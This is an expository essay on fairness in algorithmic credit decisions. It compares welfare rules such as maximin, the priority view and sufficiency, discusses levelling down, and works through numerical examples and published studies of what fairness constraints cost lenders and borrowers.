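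| Rule | Formula | Current policy (5.6 and 2.8) | Moving the advisers (4.2 and 3.5) | Refusing 40 people (2.8 and 2.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Maximize $u_0 + u_1$ | **8.4** | 7.7 | 5.6 |
| Maximin | Maximize $\min(u_0, u_1)$ | 2.8 | **3.5** | 2.8 |
| Extra weight for the worse off | Maximize $\sqrt{u_0} + \sqrt{u_1}$ | **4.04** | 3.92 | 3.35 |
| A minimum for all, here 3 points | $u_0 \ge 3$ and $u_1 \ge 3$ | Fails | **Passes** | Fails |

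The utilitarian rule, associated with Jeremy Bentham, is to maximize total utility, counting each point of utility the same whoever gets it. Maximin comes from John Rawls's *difference principle*, which allows inequalities only if they make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Rawls meant the principle for a society's basic institutions, not single firms, and he measured advantage by goods such as income instead of utility.

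Derek Parfit named the third rule the *priority view*. Under this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so the formula needs a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. The fourth rule follows Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1987 that what matters morally is that everyone has enough. Blandin and Kash also set a minimum, but they required the same share of each group to reach it, so a lender could pass even if almost nobody did.

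None of the four rules ranks refusing the 40 people above the current policy. Maximin ranks the two equally, because the worse-off group has 2.8 points under both. *Leximin*, a common refinement, breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off group, and it ranks the current policy higher.

The rules give different answers about the advisers because helping one group makes the other worse off. Ordinary loan decisions often don't involve this conflict. If the bank has enough money for every loan it wants to make, approving the applicants who score 90% and refusing those who score 40% is best for each group separately. This policy therefore gives the largest total, the highest minimum and the highest weighted sum.

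### Levelling down and the egalitarian replies

Parfit's *levelling-down objection* targets the belief that inequality is bad in itself. Anyone who holds this belief must accept that removing an inequality is an improvement in one respect, even if some people lose and nobody gains. On this view, if half of a population were blind, blinding the other half would be an improvement in one respect. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that much work on fair algorithms levels down in practice, by making a model perform worse for the groups it served best. They recommend instead setting minimum acceptable rates and raising the worse-off groups to meet them.

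Most egalitarians reply that equality is one value among several. They hold that refusing the 40 people is wrong overall because it improves equality but is much worse in other respects. At the example bank, the refusals lower average utility across both groups from 4.2 to 2.8 and remove a gap of 2.8 between them. Someone who weighs the gap against the average would support the refusals only if each point of gap counted for more than half a point of average utility.

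Another reply is that equality affects how groups stand towards each other. If one group regularly gets mortgages and the other rents from it, the renters may have less influence and respect, even if every loan decision was good for the applicant. The groups may also compete for the same houses, so that loans to one raise prices for the other. Someone who wants to raise welfare can include these effects in the utilities. That answer fails only if unequal standing is wrong even when it makes nobody's life worse. Either way, refusing 40 good applicants seems unlikely to raise the protected group's standing by much.

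Egalitarians can also treat a gap as evidence of past injustice, as Hellman does with unequal error rates. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) describes women in investment banking who get smaller portfolios and slower promotions than men. When a senior job opens, the women lose to better-qualified men in a contest that looks fair, which hides the original discrimination. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this *discrimination laundering*. A similar process can affect credit. A lender charges someone with a bad credit record a very high rate, which makes default more likely, and if the borrower defaults, lenders can use that to justify worse terms next time.

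This argument is a good reason to investigate a gap but not to level down, because refusing loans to one group does not repair what happened to the other. A lender could fully accept the argument and still aim to raise welfare.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both asked what rules people would choose for a society without knowing who they would be in it. Harsanyi concluded that they would maximize average utility, and Rawls that they would protect the worst off. In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018) apply this test to algorithms, proposing that the designer pick the model a cautious person would prefer if they knew they would be one of the people it affects but not which one.

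In one example, a model gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8, while another gives them 0.78, 0.90, 0.92, 1.10 and 1.30. The first model is better if only equality counts, but four people would gain from the second and the other would lose only 2.5%. Behind a veil of ignorance, where people don't know which of the five they will be, almost anyone would choose the second.

To score a model, Heidari and colleagues use a family of formulas from welfare economics. With $b_i$ for the benefit to person $i$,

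$$W_\alpha = \begin{cases} \sum_i b_i^{\alpha} & \text{if } \alpha > 0 \\ \sum_i \ln b_i & \text{if } \alpha = 0 \\ -\sum_i b_i^{\alpha} & \text{if } \alpha < 0 \end{cases}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the formula favors the policy with the largest total benefit. Lower values give more weight to people who are worse off, and as $\alpha$ approaches $-\infty$ the ranking approaches maximin. Three of the four rules are therefore special cases of one formula. This family of rules follows from continuity and four other conditions. A policy that makes everyone better off must rank higher, and the ranking must not change when people swap benefits, when the benefits of people unaffected by the choice of policy change, or when every benefit is multiplied by the same positive number.

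Heidari and colleagues concentrate on values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the example with five people, the formula favours the second model unless $\alpha$ is below about −64, so only someone close to strict maximin would choose the first. The choice about the debt advisers is more sensitive to $\alpha$. The formula, applied to the two group averages, favours moving the advisers once $\alpha$ falls below about −0.6.

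A lender could not use the method as it stands, because it requires positive benefits and a borrower who defaults is worse off than one who was refused. Adding a constant to every utility would fix this, but it can also change how policies rank. At $\alpha = -1$, for example, moving the advisers ranks above the current policy, but adding 20 points to each group's average reverses the order. The effect of giving extra weight to the worse off therefore depends on what level of utility counts as zero, which someone has to decide first.

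Heidari and colleagues also assume that people benefit most from a mistake in their favour. In a test on the COMPAS reoffending records, they assigned a benefit of 1.5 to a person wrongly given the favourable label, 1 to a person labelled correctly, and 0 to a person wrongly given the unfavourable label. As they required more total welfare, the racial gaps in error rates shrank, eventually to zero, because the model gave nearly everyone the favourable label. In lending, the equivalent would be to approve everyone and count each default as the best possible outcome for the borrower.

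The argument from the veil of ignorance also depends on what the veil hides. If maximin applied to each person's actual loan outcome, a lender would have to stop lending, because the worst-off person is always someone who defaulted. Maximin is plausible for loans only when it compares people's prospects before the outcome is known, or group averages.

### When a stricter constraint hurts both groups

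Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, prove that a fairness constraint does not always help the disadvantaged group, and that a stricter constraint can make everyone worse off. Someone who cares only about welfare therefore can't support a constraint simply on the assumption that it will help that group.

They study a *support vector machine*, a model that draws a boundary between positive and negative cases and places each person on one side of it, at some distance. A common fairness constraint limits how strongly these distances are associated with group membership. For two groups, this means limiting the gap between their average distances. The tolerance is $\varepsilon$, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ is stricter.

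The constraint works on distances, but an applicant cares only about which side of the boundary they are on. A small invented example shows how the two can come apart. Positive distances mean approval:

| Constraint | Distances, comparison group | Distances, protected group | Gap between averages | Approved in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 3.0, 0.2, −1.2 | 1.0, 0.2, −2.2 | 1.0 | 2 of 3 |
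| Stricter | 2.0, −0.1, −1.0 | 0.9, −0.1, −1.1 | 0.4 | 1 of 3 |

The gap falls by more than half, yet each group loses one of its two approvals.

Hu and Chen trace what happens as the fairness constraint tightens, with $\varepsilon$ shrinking. Over short ranges, the decision boundary moves without passing any applicant, and the model fits the data less well while no applicant gains. If the boundary then passes an applicant, changing their approval to a refusal, their group is worse off, the other group is no better off, and the model again fits less well. A decision-maker who always prefers the stricter constraint therefore violates the *Pareto principle*, which says that a policy at least as good for everyone should rank at least as high.

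Hu and Chen used the Adult dataset, US census records that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, to show how tightening a fairness constraint affects welfare. They compared men and women, measuring each group's welfare as the share of its members with a positive label. Welfare did not rise or fall steadily as the constraint tightened. Several stricter settings were worse than looser ones under the Pareto principle, meaning that at least one group was worse off and neither was better off.

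The theorem shows that a stricter constraint is not always better, but it does not show how often stricter constraints do harm. It also assumes that everyone benefits from a positive label. In lending, a group that loses approvals may gain welfare, as the protected group would if the example bank had been approving applicants with scores of 40% and stopped. However, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion to Hu and Chen's more recently. It derives the best decision rules under various fairness constraints and identifies cases in which the constraints leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

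Hu and Chen also show how to infer a decision-maker's priorities from its decisions. Suppose a lender has money for one more loan and gives it to an applicant who would gain 3 points instead of one who would gain 7. A lender maximizing weighted utility would do this only if it counted each of the first applicant's points at least 7/3 times as much as each of the second's. Hu and Chen's general formula sets each person's weight in inverse proportion to their gain. These weights are less informative for yes-or-no decisions, because they make every loan equally valuable and would justify approving any other set of applicants of the same size.

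### Who has a claim to benefit?

Each of the four rules needs a list of the people whose utility counts. A lender might owe equal concern to everyone who applies, or only to those who would repay. The example bank's current policy looks very different depending on the answer:

| Whose utility counts | Comparison group | Protected group | Utility difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 5.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
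| Applicants who would repay | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Applicants who would default | −8 | −2 | −6 |
| Approved applicants | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Among people who would default, those in the protected group do better because the bank refuses 90% of them, which spares them the harm of defaulting. There is no gap between the groups among approved applicants.

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (Heidari, Loi and colleagues, 2018) connects these choices to the philosophy of equal opportunity. It separates what a person is accountable for, called *effort*, from *circumstances* such as race or family background. A person's advantage from a decision is what they receive minus what their effort entitles them to. People with the same effort should have the same prospects of advantage, whatever their circumstances.

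The familiar criteria follow from different assumptions about what people are entitled to. Demographic parity follows if everyone is entitled to the same thing, equalized odds if repayers are entitled to a loan and defaulters are not, and predictive parity, extended to refused applicants, if people are accountable for their predicted risk. Heidari and colleagues conclude that the mathematical conflict between the criteria is often a conflict between moral assumptions. Usually at most one assumption is acceptable in a given setting, so there is no reason to want all the criteria at once.

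Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2024), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, state the principle more generally. With $U$ for utility, $G$ for the group and $J$ for whatever justifies unequal outcomes, a rule is fair only if

$$E[U \mid G = g, J = j] = E[U \mid G = g', J = j]$$

for all groups $g$ and $g'$ and every value of $j$. The formula leaves $J$ open. It could be need, responsibility or contribution, and a separate theory of justice has to supply it. In a program that pays families to keep children in school, for example, $J$ might be whether a child would otherwise drop out. Fairness would then require equal chances of payment for children of different races who would drop out, and likewise for those who would not.

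For loans, the obvious candidate for $J$ is whether the applicant would repay. But repayment may reflect past injustice, as Heidari and colleagues warn about outcome data in general. It also depends on the terms the lender offers. In the example of the very high interest rate, the borrower might have repaid a cheaper loan, so a lender could remove someone's claim by offering bad terms. Repayment is a sensible basis for a claim only if the loan's terms are reasonable.

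Alternatively, the economist John Roemer proposes comparing people by their rank within their own group, reasoning that nobody is accountable for the group's overall position. At the example bank, this would make the applicants ranked 41st to 80th by credit score equally deserving in both groups. Those in the comparison group get loans and gain an average of 7 points, while those in the protected group are refused and gain nothing. But even if the protected-group applicants have an equal claim to benefit, the same loans would leave them an average of 8 points worse off.

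Equal averages also don't give each person with a claim an equal chance. Castro and Loi make this point in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, responding to Sune Holm. Holm had defended equal error rates by applying John Broome's principle that equal claims deserve equal chances. When the example bank satisfies equal opportunity, it approves 90% of repayers in each group. But in the comparison group, 72 repayers are certain to get a loan and 8 are certain to be refused. Broome's principle applies to each of those 80 people individually, so the bank violates it.

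### Combining a claim with a rule

Deciding who has a claim doesn't settle whether their utilities should be equal. Heidari and colleagues note that some egalitarians would accept maximin among people with equal claims, since it departs from equality only to help the worst off. That answers the levelling-down objection. But if only repayers count, maximin favours lending to everyone, because each group's repayers then gain the full 10 points, even though the protected group would lose an average of 2 points across all its applicants. The lending audit in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* uses maximin among people with equal claims, but the lender's profit limits how far the rule can be applied.

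Heidari and colleagues tested maximin, which maximizes the average utility of the worse-off group, on crime statistics for 1,994 US communities. They set a limit on prediction error and treated communities where most residents were not white as the protected group. A rival method quickly removed the gaps in prediction errors but left the disadvantaged group with much lower utility than maximin did. The comparison is only an illustration, because they invented the utilities. Their formula gave the protected communities more utility when predictions were more favourable, and a method designed to maximize that utility will usually produce more of it than one that doesn't take it into account.

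### Stating preferences over outcomes

Some researchers would skip the search for a general criterion and ask people directly which outcomes they prefer. This approach is *consequentialist*, meaning it judges a policy by its results. Card and Smith use it to criticize the standard definitions of fairness in *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020), but they concede that it may not give a practical way to choose. Results are uncertain, people value them differently, and somebody has to add up gains and losses across people.

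Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, turn the approach into a method. Their main example is a program that pays for rides to court, since people who miss a court date risk arrest. They used 22,283 cases from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, and assumed that a ride costs $5 a mile and guarantees attendance. If the county divided $80,000 among clients to maximize attendance, it would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse.

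Officials might accept somewhat lower attendance in return for more equal spending. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues let them say how much. The policy maximizes

$$\text{average value of the outcomes} - \sum_g \lambda_g\,|c_g - c|$$

within the budget, where $c_g$ is average spending per person in group $g$, $c$ is average spending overall, and $\lambda_g$ is the price the officials put on a departure from equality. A linear program finds the best policy. Where no data exist yet, the county can learn while the program runs, by adjusting who gets rides as results come in. In simulations, this gave participants better outcomes than a fixed experiment and often found a good policy sooner.

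The method makes the trade-off visible, but it can still lead to levelling down. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues mention lenders that prefer similar lending rates across neighbourhoods. Suppose the example bank maximizes its applicants' average gain minus $\lambda$ times the sum of the groups' distances from the overall approval rate. Under the current policy, the average gain is 4.2, and approval rates of 80% and 40% are each 0.2 from the overall 60%, so the score is $4.2 - 0.4\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 3.5, the bank does best by refusing the 40 comparison applicants, which equalizes the rates and scores 2.8. Making 40 extra loans to the protected group would also equalize the rates, but it scores 2.6.

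The penalty wrongly treats a cut for one group as equal to a gain for the other. If the bank instead counted the protected group's utility twice, refusing the 40 people would never help, because it would add nothing to that group's utility.

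## What lenders lose when borrowers gain

Doubling the weight on the protected group's utility still leaves the lender's utility out of the sum. Many changes that help borrowers cost the lender money, and the amount depends on how far the lender's interests differ from the borrower's.

### Two break-even points

Suppose a lender earns $g$ when a borrower repays and loses $l$ when the borrower defaults. If $p$ is the chance of repayment, the expected profit on the loan is $pg - (1-p)l$, which is positive when

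$$p > \frac{l}{l+g}$$

The fraction on the right is the lender's break-even repayment probability. The borrower's break-even probability has the same form but uses the borrower's gain from repaying and loss from defaulting, both measured relative to being refused the loan.

Take a lender that earns 1,000 or loses 5,000, and a borrower who gains 3,000 or loses 6,000. The lender breaks even at 5,000/6,000, or 0.83, and the borrower at 6,000/9,000, or 0.67. That gives three zones:

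| Chance of repayment | Lender | Borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.83 | Gains | Gains |
| Between 0.67 and 0.83 | Loses | Gains |
| Below 0.67 | Loses | Loses |

If the borrower's break-even point is higher than the lender's, there is a fourth zone in which only the lender gains. Suppose the lender held collateral and lost only 1,000 on a default, so that it broke even at a repayment probability of 0.5. A loan to someone with a 60% chance of repaying would then earn the lender 200 on average and cost the borrower 600. In this zone, the lender has a reason to approve people it ought to refuse for their own good.

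### An example with two groups

Now give this lender (without the collateral) 1,000 applicants from group A, the comparison group, and 1,000 from group B, the protected group:

| Chance of repayment | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Lender's average result per loan | Borrower's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 300 | 700 | 2,550 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 400 | −200 | 1,200 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 300 | −2,000 | −1,500 |

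Everything turns on the middle band, where loans help borrowers and cost the lender. Five policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Profit | Average utility, A | Average utility, B | Utility difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable: only the 0.95 band | 630,000 | 1,530 | 765 | 765 |
| Equal approval, with 300 loans to B's middle band | 570,000 | 1,530 | 1,125 | 405 |
| Loans to all of B's middle band | 550,000 | 1,530 | 1,245 | 285 |
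| Full equality | 472,000 | 1,245 | 1,245 | 0 |
| Loans to both middle bands | 490,000 | 1,890 | 1,245 | 645 |

Equal approval requires 300 extra loans, costs the lender 60,000 and nearly halves the utility difference. Equal opportunity would require about 269 extra loans, cost 54,000 and leave a difference of 442. Both rules lead to too few loans if the aim is to help group B. Even under equal approval, the lender refuses 100 people in B who would gain 1,200 on average.

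Once the lender has approved all of B's middle band, more loans can't help group B, because everyone left would lose from one. Through its lending decisions, the lender can then close the remaining gap of 285 only by lowering A's average. The cheapest way is to refuse about 112 of A's 600 best applicants, which is levelling down. The lender could instead pay each applicant in B 285 in cash, but that would cost 285,000, compared with 78,000 for the refusals. A rule that requires a utility difference of zero therefore gives a profit-seeking lender a reason to hurt A instead of helping B.

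Full equality looks even worse compared with the last policy in the table, which is lending to both middle bands. That policy earns the lender 18,000 more, leaves group B exactly as well off and makes group A much better off. But its utility difference is 645, so an auditor who looked only at that number would rank it far below full equality, and below lending to B's middle band alone.

These profits leave out the costs of staff, offices and raising money. If those costs total 500,000, lending to all of B's middle band cuts net profit from 130,000 to 50,000, a fall of 62% instead of 13%, and the last two policies in the table lose money. Many studies of the cost of fairness also count only interest and defaults, so their percentages can understate the fall in net profit.

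### The cheapest way to close a gap

The lender in the example has two ways to narrow the gap. Lending to B's middle band costs it 167 for each point taken off the utility difference, and refusing good applicants in A costs 275 per point. A lender that wants to keep as much profit as possible therefore lends to B's middle band first, and refuses good applicants in A only once it has lent to everyone in that band. The policies it passes through form a *Pareto frontier*, the set of policies from which the lender can't raise fairness without lowering profit, or raise profit without lowering fairness.

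Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove that when fairness depends on each group's average utility, the best trade-offs between lender profit and fairness come from setting separate cutoffs for each group on the probability of repayment. This holds whether the goal is equality, maximin, extra weight for the worse off or a minimum for all. It also holds however engineers build the system, so the frontier formed by these trade-offs is a benchmark for any method. A court could use it to ask whether a lender could have earned as much with less inequality.

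Their more surprising result is that a cutoff is sometimes an upper limit, so that the lender prefers people who are *less* likely to repay. The two break-even points help explain when this happens. With the numbers above, refusing applicants in A with a 90% chance of repaying costs the lender 0.19 for each unit of utility removed, and refusing those with a 95% chance costs 0.27, so the lender would refuse the riskier applicants first. If it held the collateral described earlier, it would refuse the safest applicants first. It would lose 0.50 per unit by refusing people with an 80% chance and only 0.35 by refusing people with a 95% chance, because the safest borrowers would now gain a great deal relative to what they earn for the lender.

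Ordinary rate criteria can have the same effect. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) works out the most profitable decisions, under predictive parity and related constraints, for a lender that makes 7 on a good loan and loses 3 on a default. In one case the lender turns away the members of the smaller group who are most likely to repay, which few people would call fair to them. Under predictive parity, this happens because rejecting a group's best borrowers quickly brings its repayment rate down to the other group's level.

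### An audit of German loans

Hertweck and colleagues, in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, drew a frontier from the same German loan records that Blandin and Kash used. They trained a logistic regression to predict repayment and assumed that the bank charges 10% interest on every loan, loses the whole loan on a default and has no other costs. They assigned borrowers illustrative values of 10 for a repaid loan, −5 for a default, −1 for a refusal when they would have repaid and 0 for a refusal when they would have defaulted.

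The bank breaks even when $0.1p = 1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of repayment, so it needs $p$ to be 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A loan is worth 11 more than a refusal to someone who would repay and 5 less to someone who would default, so the borrower breaks even at 5/16, or about 0.31. Between 0.31 and 0.91, which is most of the probability scale, a loan on average helps the borrower and loses the bank money.

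Much of that disagreement comes from the assumptions about the bank. If it recovered half of each defaulted loan, or charged 20% interest, its break-even point would fall to 0.83. The bank also charges everyone the same rate, whereas many real lenders charge risky borrowers more.

The audit scores fairness by maximin, using the lower of the average utilities of men and women who would repay. Hertweck and colleagues tested 40,804 policies, combining 101 cutoffs for men with 101 for women and treating each cutoff as either a lower or an upper limit. Under the most profitable policy, women had the lower average utility. At the other end of the frontier between profit and fairness, everyone who would repay got a loan, and both averages reached the maximum of 10.

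Most policies on the frontier lost money. Hertweck and colleagues rule those out because a bank using them would eventually go out of business. They highlight a few of the remaining policies that score high on fairness and still make a profit. Moving from these towards the most profitable policy would give up a lot of fairness for a little more profit. They offer no principle for choosing a point on the frontier and leave that choice to the people involved.

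The audit is a clear demonstration of the method, but its fairness score contains less than the four utilities suggest. If the bank approves a share $T$ of a group's repayers, their average utility is

$$10T - (1-T) = 11T - 1$$

The score is thus a rescaled version of the approval rate among repayers, which is the rate that equal opportunity compares. It leaves out the −5 for a default, so the fairest policy can include loans to people with almost no chance of repaying. If the score counted every applicant, loans to people below 0.31 would lower it, and the frontier would end before the bank had lent to everyone.

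Lending to everyone would also be ruinous. About 30% of the applicants in the data are bad risks, so if defaulters borrow as much as others, the bank earns 7 pfennigs and loses 30 for every mark it lends.

### What fairness has cost in tests on real data

Kozodoi and colleagues, in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, measured the cost on seven sets of credit records, each with between 1,000 and 307,511 borrowers or applicants. They compared people under 25 with older people and tested eight methods for making a model fairer. Their measure of unfairness is close to the average of two gaps in approval rates between the two groups, one among repayers and the other among defaulters. It would be 0.30 for the example bank from the first section.

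Bringing this measure below 0.2 reduced profit by an average of 4.91%, or less than one cent for each euro lent. Bringing it to zero reduced profit by more than 35%. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that lenders can cut discrimination to a reasonable level at fairly low cost.

A gap of 0.2 is still large, however. A lender would meet that standard if it approved 80% of the older people who would repay and 61% of the younger ones, with a similar gap among defaulters. The low cost of reaching 0.2 is a poor guide to the cost of reaching 0.05. The figures also come from the best of many models, picked after the test results were known, so a lender that had to choose a method in advance would probably do worse.

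Their definition of profit is also a problem. They assume that a repaid loan earns about 27% of the amount lent. A default costs nothing in 55% of cases, the whole loan in 10% and something in between in the rest, for an average loss of 27.5%. A lender would therefore break even at a repayment probability of 0.51. But their formula also subtracts the missed interest whenever the lender refuses someone who would have repaid. This counts the interest twice, once as income from approvals and once as a penalty for refusals, and lowers the break-even point to 0.34. As a result, the formula favors some loans on which a real lender would lose money, and the reported percentages are not shares of the profit in a bank's accounts.

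The lender's loss depended as much on the choice of method as on the degree of fairness. One method, which changes decisions near the cutoff to favour younger applicants over older ones, cut unfairness by about 75% and profit by 31%. Another, which penalizes the model during training when its predictions are associated with age, cut unfairness by only 9% and profit by 4%. A third, meant to produce equalized odds, cut profit by 60% and made the gap in error rates 11% worse. Because the third method failed to do what it was meant to do, its lost profit cannot be treated as the cost of fairness.

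Separate cutoffs are a more direct method. In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia tested them for low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods, using a random sample of US credit files from 2000 to 2021. They defined these neighbourhoods as census tracts where the median income is less than 80% of the median for the metropolitan area, or for the state if the tract is outside a metropolitan area. Among people who were up to date on their debts, 14.0% in these tracts fell at least 90 days behind on some account within two years, compared with 7.8% elsewhere.

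They trained two models, a logistic regression and a more sophisticated one built from many decision trees, and tested them on later years. An imaginary lender earned 1 unit from a good borrower and lost 4 on a defaulter, which makes its break-even point 0.8. (Meursault and colleagues say that the ratio can be as high as 6 to 1 for prime credit cards and closer to 3 to 1 for subprime ones, so break-even points of about 0.86 and 0.75.)

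In the most recent data used to set the cutoffs, the better model with one cutoff for everyone approved 91% of the people in richer areas who would repay and 85% of those in poorer areas. Lowering the cutoff in poorer areas until both rates were about 91% cost the lender about 0.6% of its profit. Nobody in richer areas lost a loan, because the cutoff there stayed the same.

That small figure is an average over the whole business, and only about 18% of the people in the sample who were up to date on their debts lived in the poorer areas. By a rough calculation, the same loss would be at least 3% of the lender's profit in those areas. If a lender worked mainly in such areas, its total profit would fall by most of that percentage.

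Two of the study's results are also hard to reconcile. In the poorer areas, the lower cutoff raised the share of people who got a loan and repaid it from 58.6% to 68.2%, and the share who got one and defaulted from 2.3% to 4.1%. For every 100 people, that is 9.6 more repaid loans and 1.8 more defaults. If the lender gains 1 unit per repaid loan and loses 4 per default, it would gain 9.6 units and lose 7.2, so its profit should have risen. The study reports a fall and does not explain the difference. It is safer to conclude that the cost was small than to rely on the exact 0.6%.

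About 84% of the extra loans went to people who repaid. On average, the extra loans helped borrowers as long as a default did less than 5.3 times as much harm as a repaid loan did good. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*, a guide to the study, lists aggressive debt collection, court action and a lower credit score among the possible harms of default.

Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of *One threshold doesn't fit all*, stress that better models more than make up for the cost of equal access. In the working paper, the better model with equal access earned just under 995 on a scale where the highest profit was 1,000, while the older model with one cutoff earned just under 990. A lender could therefore adopt both changes and still earn more than before. Equal access would still reduce profit, since the lender could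 adopt the better model alone and keep the extra profit. Meursault and colleagues suggest testing the idea in special purpose credit programs, which are now largely closed to companies.

*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) found, as Hardt and colleagues did, that demographic parity generally cost more than equal opportunity. But every model it compared lost money, at 10% interest and a 70% loss on each default. A lender in that position would do best to stop lending, so the comparison supports few conclusions about what fairness costs lenders.

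The better evidence suggests that modest improvements in fairness cost lenders little, while exactly equalizing error rates is expensive. It is less informative about the cost of closing a gap in utility, because these studies equalized rates.

### How a rule changes what lenders want to know

All these estimates assume the lender's model stays fixed. Over time, a fairness rule also changes how much the lender gains from improving the model. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* cites a 2022 study in which parity rules left everyone worse off, including the protected group, because firms had less reason to invest in accuracy.

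The two-group example shows how this can happen. Suppose new data would reveal exactly which 240 of the 300 people in A's middle band will repay. With no fairness rule, the lender would approve them and earn 240,000 more. Under equal approval, it must match each new loan in A with one in B. The first 100 matches cost only 200 each, because B has 100 people left with an 80% chance of repaying. After that, each match costs 2,000, more than the 1,000 the lender earns in A, so it would stop at 100. The new data would then be worth 80,000 instead of 240,000. The other 140 people in A would go without loans, although the lender knew they would repay.

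By contrast, equal approval makes data about group B more valuable to the lender. Data identifying the repayers in B's middle band would be worth 320,000 without the rule and 376,000 with it, because the lender could fill its required approvals with people who repay. Meursault and colleagues similarly hope that lenders will invest in better data on poorer areas. In this example, equal approval discourages research into the group that already does well and encourages research into the other. Whether everyone is worse off depends on which kind of research is cheaper and more useful.

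### Do a lender's losses and a borrower's harm share a scale?

The lender and the borrower both gain from a loan when the repayment probability is 0.95, and both lose when it is 0.50, so many decisions don't require weighing the lender's money against the borrower's welfare. That comparison is needed only for applicants in between, or when the lender refuses good applicants to close a gap.

*Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) gives a rule for doing the weighing. Let $\pi$ be the expected profit on a loan, $w$ the expected gain in welfare and $\alpha$ the weight on welfare, between 0 and 1. The lender should approve the loan if

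$$(1-\alpha)\,\pi + \alpha w \ge 0$$

For the middle band, $\pi$ is −200 and $w$ is 1,200, so the lender should approve when $\alpha$ is at least 1/7. At that weight, one unit of borrower welfare counts a sixth as much as one unit of profit. Anyone who thinks it should count for more would make the loans in both groups, because the rule does not depend on group. This is the policy with a utility difference of 645.

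As the lender approves applicants who are less likely to repay, borrowers gain less welfare for each unit of profit it gives up. An applicant with an 82% chance of repaying gains about 17 units of welfare per unit of profit. The gain falls to 6 at 80% and to less than 0.4 at 70%. A lender with a limited budget for helping borrowers should therefore start with applicants just below its break-even point.

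Whether loans to B's middle band do more good than harm depends on how gains and losses are weighted. If the utilities are sums of money and all count equally, the loans produce a net gain of 400,000, because borrowers gain 480,000 and the lender loses 80,000. The borrowers' 480,000 is itself a net figure, since 320 of the 400 borrowers gain 3,000 each and the other 80 lose 6,000 each. Someone who thinks a loss of this kind should count twice as much as an equal gain would put the borrowers' net benefit at zero.

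No such addition is possible in the audit of German loans, because it measures the bank's profit in marks and the borrowers' utility in points that have meaning only relative to each other. Multiplying all the points by 100 would leave the frontier's shape and the best policies unchanged. This is an advantage for anyone who doubts that profit and utility can be compared, and it is why the audit ends with a set of policies to choose from instead of a recommendation.

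A lender's loss also differs in kind from a borrower's, because a company does not suffer when it loses 80,000, though people connected to it may. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) mentions the bank, its stockholders and the wider community as possible stakeholders in mortgage decisions, but for simplicity considers only the applicants. Including the others would require knowing who bears the lender's loss and how much each of them loses.

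### Who finally pays

Suppose the lender makes all 400 loans to B's middle band and gives up 80,000. If it cannot raise its prices, its owners bear the loss. If the owners are many and rich, the loss may be trivial to each of them, which would strengthen the case for the loans. It would matter more if the lender were a small credit union, whose customers own it.

If the lender can raise its prices, other borrowers may pay for its loss. The lender would need about 94 more from each borrower in the 0.95 band who repays. A third of that money would come from group B, which makes up 300 of the 900 people in the band. The utility difference would fall a little further, from 285 to 258, but part of B's gain would have come from B's own best applicants.

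Competition limits how much of the cost a lender can pass on to its customers. If only one lender makes the extra loans, its safest customers can go to a rival that charges less, and its owners will have to bear most of the cost. If the law requires every lender to make similar loans, all of them face the higher cost and can pass more of it on.

The people who get the extra loans could also pay for them. Charging them an additional 250 when they repay would bring in 200 per loan on average, which is what the lender loses. These borrowers would still gain 1,000 each on average, and nobody else would lose anything. The utility difference would be 365 instead of 285. This seems the best solution where it works, but a higher charge can push people into default. If it lowered the chance of repayment from 80% to 78%, the lender would again lose 125 per loan. Laws that cap interest rates may also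 rule out the charge.

Finally, the state could guarantee part of each loan. For the lender to break even on the middle band, the state would have to cover 1,000 of the 5,000 the lender loses on each default. With 80 defaults expected among the 400 loans, taxpayers would pay 80,000, the same amount the owners would otherwise have lost. Defenders of one standard for all applicants would probably prefer this arrangement.

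A guarantee open to both groups would make the lender willing to serve both middle bands. It would cost taxpayers 140,000, or 185,000 if it also covered the 45 defaults expected in the 0.95 band, where the lender would have made the loans anyway. Group B would gain as much as before, but the utility difference would be 645 instead of 285.

A guarantee that is too generous would harm the people it was meant to help. If the state covered 4,500 of each 5,000 loss, the lender would break even at a repayment probability of 0.33. On a loan to someone with a 50% chance of repaying, the lender would earn 250 on average and the borrower would lose 1,500. The state should cover no more than 3,000 of each loss, so that the lender's break-even point doesn't fall below the borrower's.

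## Whether loans help or harm borrowers near the cutoff

The right size for a loan guarantee depended on the borrower's break-even point, the repayment probability at which a loan's expected benefit to the borrower equals its expected harm. In the example, this was 0.67 because a default harmed the borrower twice as much as a repaid loan helped. The best-known simulation of fair lending uses the same ratio. Evidence about real borrowers comes mainly from lenders that approved some rejected applicants at random, and it covers only a few kinds of loan.

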